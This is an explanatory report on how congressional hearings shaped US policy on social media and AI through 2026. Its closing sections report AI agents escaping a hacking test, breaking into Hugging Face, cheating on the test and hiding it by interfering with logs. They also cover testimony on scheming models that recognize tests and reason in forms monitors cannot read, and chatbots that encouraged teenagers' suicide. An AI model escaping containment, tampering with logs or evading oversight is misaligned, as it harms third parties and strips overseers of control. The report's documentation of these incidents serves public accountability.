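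| Officials in closed session on TikTok | Hours before the committee vote | Close on ownership, but the evidence is secret | TikTok's call campaign, the Gaza war, the aid package |
| Berry and her mother | Days after the bill's introduction, 11 months before the law | Close: a crime and a deadline for removal | The first lady, company support, the spread of AI tools |

Haugen's documents gave senators new information to compare with what Facebook's executives had told them, and the states could build on it in court. But she did not give members a remedy that both chambers would accept, and even the sponsors who admired her dropped her central request.

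Of these hearings, the closed session on TikTok has the strongest evidence of influence from timing. The committee voted unanimously for the bill the same day, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the sponsors had already written the bill, and most of the members voting had distrusted the company for at least a year. The officials probably made members more confident in their suspicions and made a quick vote easier to justify. Because the session was secret, opponents could not answer the evidence and voters could not judge it.

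Victims and parents made the problem hard to ignore, and they could describe failures that company witnesses had glossed over, such as months of unanswered removal requests. Their accounts alone do not explain which bills passed. Bride and Berry both moved senators, and KOSA got 91 votes, but only Berry's cause became law. Almost nobody defends publishing a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl, and a platform can meet a 48-hour deadline for removing one without redesigning its service. A duty to reduce depression among teenagers, by contrast, would affect how a company chooses what to show them.

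Even a narrow request from victims can stall when it would place a heavier burden on others. In January 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Mollenkamp reported that in mid-November, Paris Hilton and other advocates were still urging the House to take it up.

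## Artificial intelligence from 2016 to 2024

Congress held its first hearing on artificial intelligence as a whole on November 30, 2016. OpenAI's witness asked senators to fund research but did not ask for regulation. By 2023 the company's chief executive was asking for a federal licensing agency. Congress had already passed one major AI law, which organized the government's own research, but it ended 2024 without passing a law to regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems.

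### The first hearing

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the 2016 session for a Senate Commerce subcommittee. He opened by warning that ceding AI leadership to China or Russia could threaten national security, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The Computing Research Association's post *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) lists four witnesses: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a year-old nonprofit.

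In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman asked the government to maintain or increase its spending on basic AI research, which he put at about $1.1 billion in 2015. He wanted public contests and measurements to help officials tell real progress from hype, and regular meetings between agencies and companies about safety, security and ethics. He did not ask for a regulator. He also cited a paper on safety research whose first author, Dario Amodei, testified to the Senate in 2023.

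Congress later did much of what Brockman wanted on research, but he was largely endorsing recommendations that the White House had published that autumn.

### A commission that drafted its own legislation

Representative Elise Stefanik of New York introduced a bill in March 2018 to create a national commission on AI, and Congress included the idea in the defense act that President Trump signed that August. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Three of the four witnesses from 2016, Horvitz, Moore and Chien, became commissioners, which gave them about three years to advise Congress instead of one session.

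The commission issued recommendations before its final report, due in March 2021, because its members reasoned that Congress would be writing the 2021 budget and defense bills in the meantime. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published that March, has a table of proposed new funding for particular agencies, such as $450 million for the National Science Foundation (NSF). A second appendix contains proposed statutory text, which the staff wrote mainly for the annual defense bill.

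Stefanik and James Langevin of Rhode Island, who led the House subcommittee responsible for military technology, turned the proposals into 11 amendments. The subcommittee heard from Schmidt and three other commissioners on September 17, 2020. By then the House had already passed its defense bill with the amendments, as both members noted in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). The commissioners had gotten the provisions into the bill before the hearing, through documents and conversations with staff.

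President Trump vetoed the final defense bill that December, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. The table compares several of the commission's March proposals with the law.

| Commission's proposal, March 2020 | Law enacted in January 2021 |
|---|---|
| A task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data, and a five-year trial of it | A task force led by NSF, which first had to investigate whether such a resource was feasible and advisable |
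| A steering committee on emerging technology, with three chairs from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies | A Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology |
| The head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center to report to the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary | The head reports to the deputy secretary |
| Training in AI for the Pentagon's hiring staff, and a trial of hiring people on their portfolios instead of résumés | Both, along with other changes to hiring and training |
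| Twice as much money for non-defense AI research in one year, for a total of $2 billion | Permission to spend several billion dollars over later years, with the actual money left to separate spending laws |

Leishman (2021) reports in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* that the commission claimed the act contained more than 19 of its recommendations. The engineering site All About Circuits counted 17, probably because the two used different standards for how much of a proposal had to survive. For the research resource, for example, the commissioners had drafted a mandate to launch a trial, but Congress ordered a study first. The study took until January 2023, and NSF began a trial a year later.

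Even with such changes, the commission gave Congress more to work with than Brockman had. Brockman suggested that NSF could explore paying academics more, and a member who liked the idea still had to find someone to write a bill. The commission's draft on the research resource named the two officials who would lead the task force, gave them 30 days to set it up and 180 days to produce a plan, and defined terms such as "ownership" and "governance". Langevin and Stefanik could start from that text, and they had a defense bill to put it in.

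Unlike a witness at a single hearing, the commission could also follow up on its proposals. NSCAI's *Final Report* contained more draft legislation and draft executive orders. Later in 2021 a House committee approved another 11 amendments from Langevin and Stefanik, again based on the commission's work, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The defense act for 2022 then required the Pentagon to report on what it had done about the recommendations.

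Besides drafting, the commission had the advantage of answering to the committees that wrote the defense bill, and most of its proposals gave agencies money, staff or new offices, which few members of Congress had reason to oppose. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) welcomed its call for risk assessments and an independent auditor of government AI, but criticized it for proposing no substantive limits on how the government could use AI. In Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, rejects the idea that the commission was independent and describes its members as basically current and former chiefs and senior managers of big technology companies. That overstates the case, because the commission also had university leaders and former officials, but its members did include Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of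 Oracle, whose companies sold computing services to the government.

### The National AI Initiative Act

The same defense act also contained the National AI Initiative Act, which came from a different group. Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the leaders of the House Science Committee, had introduced it as a separate bill in March 2020. Kendra Horn of Oklahoma added it to the defense bill at the Armed Services Committee's markup, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020).

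University computer scientists had a strong claim to have shaped the bill. CRA's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020) says their research roadmap heavily influenced it, and notes that the Senate's defense bill had nothing equivalent in July. Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also says the institute helped shape the plan for a research resource. Several groups were pressing for that resource, so the commission cannot take sole credit for that provision either.

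The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, a committee of agencies to write a strategic plan, and an outside advisory committee. Congress gave the advisers a wide brief that includes competition with other countries, legal responsibility for AI systems and progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work (*National AI Initiative Act*, 2021, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The initiative ends ten years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

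For companies, the most important part told NIST, the standards agency involved in the Clipper chip, to write a framework for judging whether AI systems are trustworthy. The law firm Wiley, in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, stressed that the framework would be voluntary. NIST published it in January 2023. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and members of Congress were hearing about AI from constituents as well as experts.

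### Altman's licensing proposal

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI". Its chair was Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. Blumenthal began the first hearing, on May 16, 2023, by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. He said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

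Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each of the three witnesses which rules they would write. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave three:

1. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could take the license away.
2. The agency would set safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developers' control.
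3. Independent experts would audit companies to check that their models met those standards.

Altman did not want the rules to cover small companies, academic researchers or open-source projects working at a smaller scale. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and a frequent critic of AI companies, proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after they went on sale, and funding for safety research.

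Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men about the need for a new agency. She thought existing regulators should govern particular uses of AI according to their risk, so that a hiring tool would face stricter rules than one that recommends restaurants. She also thought people should know when they were dealing with a machine.

Senator Richard Durbin said he could not remember big companies coming to Congress and pleading for regulation. Critics suspected that OpenAI hoped to keep out rivals who could not afford a license. The threshold would have exempted the smallest rivals, but a company would have had to cross it to catch up with OpenAI. Licensing could still have served both Altman's interests and the public's, and Marcus, who had no product to protect, wanted something even stricter. By 2025 Altman had turned against requiring government approval before release.

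### The scientists and the September framework

On July 25 the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei gave the most specific warning. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models could supply some of the steps that are hard to find in textbooks or online, though not reliably. He expected that within two or three years, without safeguards, the models might be able to supply all of those steps.

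Amodei asked Congress to protect advanced chips and models from theft, to require tests of each powerful new model before release, and to fund better tests, particularly at NIST. Bengio wanted licenses, audits and far more public research, including research on defenses against AI systems that escape human control. Russell wanted a regulatory agency, a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, and a shut-off mechanism for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. He also thought the government should be able to order unsafe systems off the market.

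Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation on September 8. It had five parts:

- An independent body would license advanced general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses, and would have the power to audit the companies.
- The body and private citizens could take companies to court over harm, and Section 230 would not protect AI companies.
- Export controls would keep advanced models and chips from China and other rivals.
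- Developers would have to disclose how their models were trained and how accurate they were, label AI-generated images, and tell users when they were dealing with AI.
- Companies would have to protect children and give people control over their personal data.

Four days later the senators questioned Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith endorsed licensing for advanced models. Dally doubted that any country could contain the technology. Hartzog warned that transparency and ethical principles were half measures unless Congress also limited what companies could do.

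Blumenthal had said that he could trace the framework's proposals to Altman and other witnesses. That is plausible for licensing and audits, since those proposals closely match the testimony and the senators published the framework less than four months after Altman spoke. The provisions on lawsuits probably came from the senators themselves. At the May hearing, Hawley had raised the idea of letting people sue AI companies, and in June he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 protection from AI.

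The table sets the requests from the May and July hearings beside their results.

| Witness | Main requests | Result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Licensing agency, safety standards, outside audits | Licensing and audits in the framework; no statute |
| Marcus | Safety review before release, a monitoring agency, research money | An independent regulator in the framework; no statute |
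| Montgomery | Rules for risky uses, disclosure to users, no new agency | No new agency, but no rules for risky uses either |
| Amodei | Protection against theft, tests before release, money for NIST | A small testing institute at NIST and voluntary tests; no required tests |
| Bengio | Licenses, audits, research on safety and defense | Licensing and audits in the framework; no statute |
| Russell | A regulator, disclosure to users, shut-off mechanisms, recalls | A regulator and disclosure in the framework; no statute |

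Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce the framework as a bill in that Congress. A new regulator would have needed 60 votes in the Senate and the consent of other committees, including Commerce, where Cruz, the senior Republican, opposed heavy regulation of AI. According to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023), Congress's only success on AI policy that year was a set of small provisions in the annual defense bill.

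The White House moved faster. Vice President Harris had met Altman, Amodei and other company leaders on May 4, before the first hearing. On July 21, seven companies promised the White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The order covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. This threshold resembled Altman's, but companies above it only had to report their results and did not need permission. The May 4 meeting shows that officials were already working on the subject by then, so the hearings may have encouraged the order but did not start it.

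### Who testified

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines all six hearings, covering 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, for evidence that the industry shaped how senators understood AI. Rachel Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then used thematic coding, grouping statements of usually about three lines into themes. She also noted which ideas about AI the speakers shared.

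She found three:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems could not do it. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.
- **Nobody can stop AI.** Dally said the genie was out of the bottle. Blumenthal said a pause in development was not going to happen, although Bengio and Russell had both signed a letter asking for one.
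- **American companies advance American values.** Witnesses presented light regulation as the American way and contrasted it with China's. Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

Leach concludes that these ideas led senators to overlook present harms, such as scams, discrimination and the environmental cost of data centers. The cancer example supports her argument well, because it shows a senator repeating a claim without its original qualification.

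Her claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is weaker. At one point she counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but her appendix lists 21 people and labels eight of them solely as technology industry. Three others, Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, have mixed labels that include the industry, and two more are former insiders. Counting all of them as industry representatives gives 13 of 21, but that total includes some of the industry's best-known critics. The selection was narrow in another way, since the appendix lists nobody from a labor union or a consumer group.

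Leach coded the statements alone, so no one checked whether a second reader would sort them the same way. She also did not count how often each theme appeared, so a reader cannot tell whether a quotation is typical. The method cannot show who influenced whom. For example, Senator Cory Booker said in May 2023 that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, four months before Dally used the same image. Cruz had framed AI as a contest with China in 2016, before any witness had spoken.

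Thematic coding also cannot show how testimony affected legislation. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework called for licenses and lawsuits, which were considerably tougher than what IBM or NVIDIA had suggested. It would probably have looked more like Montgomery's proposal if the senators had simply adopted the industry's preferences. No law passed, which may have satisfied an industry that prefers weak rules, but that outcome had other causes, including the division of power among committees.

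### The case for hearing from builders

A committee that left out AI companies would miss information that nobody else has. In 2023, only people at Anthropic and its contractors knew how its models had performed in the biological tests, and outside researchers could not have repeated the tests without Anthropic's cooperation. Much of the expertise has also moved into companies. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) found that 65 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2019, up from 44 percent in 2010.

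Executives' public statements can also be useful later. Altman's endorsement of licensing is on the record, so senators could compare it with what he said two years afterward.

Executives choose which facts to bring, and Blumenthal and Hawley dealt with this problem partly by putting at least one academic on each of the first three panels. Academics can question an executive's reasoning but, unlike former employees, they usually cannot contradict a claim about what happened inside the company.

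### The former insiders

The last of the six hearings, on September 17, 2024, had four witnesses who had worked in or with AI companies. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board and voted in November 2023 to remove Altman, who returned within days. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff, Mitchell had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta.

Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's internal controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI's newest system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence, which he thought could arrive in as little as three years. Toner told senators that many people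 outside the companies treated artificial general intelligence as science fiction, while people inside were seriously trying to build it.

Toner favored starting with modest steps, including disclosure rules for companies developing the riskiest systems, outside audits, clearer legal liability and protection for employees who report dangers. Saunders wanted similar protection and a government office that employees could contact. His former employer had told departing staff they could lose their shares unless they signed agreements not to criticize it, and it dropped the practice only after journalists exposed it in May 2024.

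Congress passed none of these measures before its term ended three and a half months later. Senators introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in 2025. Unlike Haugen, Saunders had no cache of documents to hand over, so senators had to rely largely on his word about the security gaps.

### The Insight Forums and the 2024 roadmap

While Blumenthal's subcommittee held its hearings, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized a separate series of nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer argued that ordinary hearings moved too slowly and that senators needed a basic education first.

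The first forum took place the day after the September framework hearing. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates met with union leaders, civil-rights advocates and researchers. Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. More than 60 senators attended, far more than a hearing usually attracts, but the organizers kept out the press and public and did not let senators question the guests aloud. Elizabeth Warren objected to billionaires lobbying senators in private without facing questions, and Hawley stayed away.

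In private meetings, members cannot perform for the cameras, as Brian Schatz complained they did in the social media hearings, and guests may speak more frankly. Schumer's office published written statements from many guests, but without a transcript, outsiders cannot check who persuaded whom or compare an executive's remarks with what the company later did.

The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research, a figure they took from the AI commission's 2021 final report. They did not draft a bill, and on regulation they mostly asked committees to consider questions such as when the government should require tests before a model's release.

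Civil-society groups, several of whose leaders had attended the forums, responded with their own report, in which they complained that the roadmap offered money to the industry and little protection to the public. Congress did not provide the $32 billion. Schumer's process may also have delayed other bills, since committee chairs had reason to wait for his plan, which appeared less than six months before the election.

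### The AI Safety Institute

The closest thing to a new AI agency came from the executive branch. On November 1, 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. Officials timed the announcement to coincide with an AI safety summit in Britain, which was creating its own institute. The US institute's staff would develop tests for dangerous capabilities and examine new models, but they could not license a model or stop its release.

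The Commerce Department did not need Congress to create the AI Safety Institute, because NIST already had the power to develop standards and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had given it a role in AI. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in a spending law in March 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, its staff and their British counterparts tested models from both companies.

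The institute matched Amodei's July request for money and testing at NIST more closely than anything else that followed the hearings. But British plans, the White House's own work and NIST's existing role explain its creation at least as well as his request does.

Members then tried to establish the institute in law so that a later administration could not close it at will. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill in September. In October, more than 60 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, urged Congress to pass such a law by the end of the year. Neither bill got a floor vote.

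The bills failed for several reasons. The House and Senate versions differed, even in the name of the body they would create, which the House called the "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". In December, sponsors needed to attach a compromise to a must-pass bill, but negotiators left it out of the defense act. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and after the party won the November elections, its members had little reason to make permanent an institute associated with that order. Cruz was also about to become chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Company support was not enough, perhaps because the companies already had their voluntary agreements and would lose little if the bills died.

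President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open, but its director left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on the capabilities of foreign models. He also told it to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. It remained the companies' contact for voluntary testing. Lutnick made these changes without a vote in Congress.

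## Artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026

On May 8, 2025, Sam Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. Two years earlier, Altman had listed a federal licensing agency first among the rules he proposed. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe toward requiring government approval before release, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted one light federal framework because he did not see how a company could comply with 50 different sets of state rules.

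By the time Altman testified in 2025, President Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety tests, and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones. OpenAI was also raising huge sums for data centers and needed the administration's goodwill. The chairman Altman now faced opposed rules, while the one in 2023 had been looking for them. His testimony on both occasions shows fairly well what a company thought it could usefully ask for, but it is a poor guide to what he believed.

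### The attempt to block state laws

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so states were writing their own rules. Colorado had enacted a law against discrimination by automated systems, Tennessee had outlawed the unauthorized cloning of a singer's voice, and legislators across the country had introduced hundreds of other bills. In mid-May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of the Republicans' main tax and spending bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate rather than 60 votes. The committee held a hearing on AI regulation a week later, too late for its witnesses to affect the text. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

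Senate rules require every part of such a bill to affect the budget, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. A state that wanted a share of a new fund would have to agree not to regulate AI. Forty attorneys general and many Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state's musicians wanted to keep its law against voice cloning, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

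Senators' support for state regulation was weaker than the vote suggests. Many of the Republicans among the 99, including Cruz, had been ready to pass the ban a day earlier, and they abandoned it once the compromise collapsed and the ban no longer had the votes to pass. Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill.

The House Judiciary Committee had taken up the subject on September 18, at a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, testified. *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards* (Richards, 2025) drew on his research with Woodrow Hartzog, who had told senators in 2023 that transparency rules alone were half measures.

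President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with those laws, and asked for draft legislation to preempt state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress or a court can do that, so the White House was still offering senators a trade for preemption in June 2026.

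Meanwhile, California had enacted some of what Helen Toner and William Saunders asked the Senate for in 2024. Its September 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. The law had its own origins in California, including a bill that failed the year before and a report from a panel of academics. A federal ban on state AI laws could have overridden the California law.

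### Parents testify about chatbots

On September 16, 2025, Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee on crime heard from three parents. Matthew Raine's son Adam had killed himself that April, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine said the chatbot had gone from helping with homework to being "a confidant and then a suicide coach". Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died at 14 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. A Texas mother, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had harmed himself after using the same service. When she sued, the company argued that the terms he had accepted at 15 required private arbitration and limited its liability to $100.

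The parents wanted safeguards for minors, testing before release, and a way to hold companies responsible in court. Two bills followed within six weeks:

- The AI LEAD Act, from Richard Durbin and Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue a developer over a defective design.
- The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban companion chatbots for minors, require companies to check ages, and make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct or encourages suicide.

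Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both closely match the testimony, and Hawley, who chaired the hearing, sponsored both. But he had begun investigating Meta a month before the hearing, after Reuters published internal company rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

Companies changed their products faster than Congress acted, though mostly in response to pressure from elsewhere. OpenAI announced parental controls two weeks before the hearing, just after Raine sued it, and Altman published plans for estimating users' ages on the morning of the hearing. Character.AI said in October that it would stop minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including these two, to explain how they protected children.

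The lawsuits have continued, and by August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen over deaths, mental distress and alleged danger to the public, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that "complete political gridlock" in Washington left firms like his to do the work of public prosecutors.

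### The incidents of summer 2026

AI agents carry out tasks on their own, using software and the internet, instead of only answering questions. On June 4, 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on how agents and other advanced models affect cybersecurity. The witnesses included Sandra Joyce of Google and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). The opening remarks, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, included a warning that software that plans and acts on its own is an attack surface that existing defenses were never built to protect.

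Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, testified that developers had fixed only 6 percent of 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed through Anthropic's AI model, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. He was mainly worried that attackers would use AI to exploit the rest. The next month, an event that involved no human attacker got Congress's attention.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quartz (2026) identifies the model behind them as GPT-5.6 Sol. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, reports in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the agents roamed the internet for four days, used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, and targeted a customer of another AI company. In the following weeks,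 Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute announced serious containment failures of their own, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026).

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The incident plainly prompted them to introduce it, since Lieu cited it in announcing the bill. Lieu had been writing AI bills for years and had one ready when the news broke.

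By mid-September three senators had proposals as well. John Kennedy, who had asked Altman for his three rules in 2023, wanted to make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and Hawley had a bill on testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that few people in the Capitol expected a vote on any of them. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

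The companies' chief executives had become more willing than the senators to restrain the industry. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Rahm Emanuel, Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never had an industry ask for regulation in his career. Durbin had said nearly the same after Altman's testimony in 2023, but no law had resulted.

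### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management, part of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, held a hearing on September 30 titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026). Five witnesses testified under oath, none of whom worked for a company that builds frontier models. At Blumenthal's first AI hearing in 2023, two of the three witnesses were company executives.

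**What the agents did.** Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, he tells senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. He supplied many himself, and Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports them:

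1. OpenAI started about 10,000 agents on a test of their hacking skills.
2. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.
4. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test, and they spent days hiding this, partly by trying to interfere with logs.

Painter described the break-in as "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". His testimony was better evidence than Congress usually gets about what happens inside an AI company because he had an outside team's findings, whereas Saunders could offer senators only his own word in 2024. But OpenAI had decided how much the team could see. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified on the same panel, said that there had been several rogue swarms and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. He said METR had been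 able to examine one incident, with six days on the premises.

**The next incident may be harder to see.** Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies what he calls scheming, where a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing some other goal. Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, uses one task to show how fast models were improving, speeding up the code that trains a small model. Claude made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

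Researchers have relied heavily on two ways to catch a scheming model, and Hobbhahn thought both were getting weaker. One is to test the model, but models increasingly recognize tests and can behave well until they are over. The other is to read its chain of thought, the text it generates as it works through a problem. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form people could not follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. He said that training another model to translate would be a brittle solution and that nobody had a reliable one.

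He asked Congress to require embedded evaluations, in which independent researchers get the same access as employees while a company is still developing a model. He also wanted companies to monitor models during training and internal use, and to keep the models' chain of thought readable.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, addressed the question Hawley cared about most, which was who pays when a rogue agent causes harm. Victims can already sue under state law for negligence, by proving that the developer was careless, or for a defective product. Regulators can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking statutes generally require proof that someone meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant its agents to attack Hugging Face.

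Ohm wanted Congress to impose strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or harm to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage whether or not it was careless. He also proposed letting victims sue developers under the federal hacking law, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in August that courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI makers without a new law.

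Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, told senators that people are still behind most attacks. His example came from Monterrey, Mexico, where someone attacking a water utility used an AI system that pointed out the network running the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its equipment's default passwords. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. Gaudette asked for updated rules on sharing information about threats and for one clear federal contact during an attack, which were the most modest requests of the day and would have cost the AI companies the least.

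Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, partly in protest, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he argued that the Hugging Face agents mattered most as a preview of what could happen if companies hand AI research over to AI. The companies' swarms could then be hundreds of times larger, and staff would depend on the models' own explanations to know what was going on. He put the chance of that automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. His group's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved the likely date earlier, to 2027.

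Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose incident logs and how much computing power they devote to safety research. He also wanted the government to make them cut the share they spend on AI research and development from around half to something like 10 percent. He suggested checking whether companies were slowing down by seeing whether the trend toward automated research bent downward. No other witness asked the companies to give up as much.

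### How the senators responded

Hawley compared an AI agent to any other product. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. That describes strict liability, but the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he had announced the day before the hearing with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so it is harder for a victim to prove than carelessness. The bill would therefore require less of companies than Ohm recommended. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. Since Hawley had already announced the bill, Ohm's testimony could only have changed its details.

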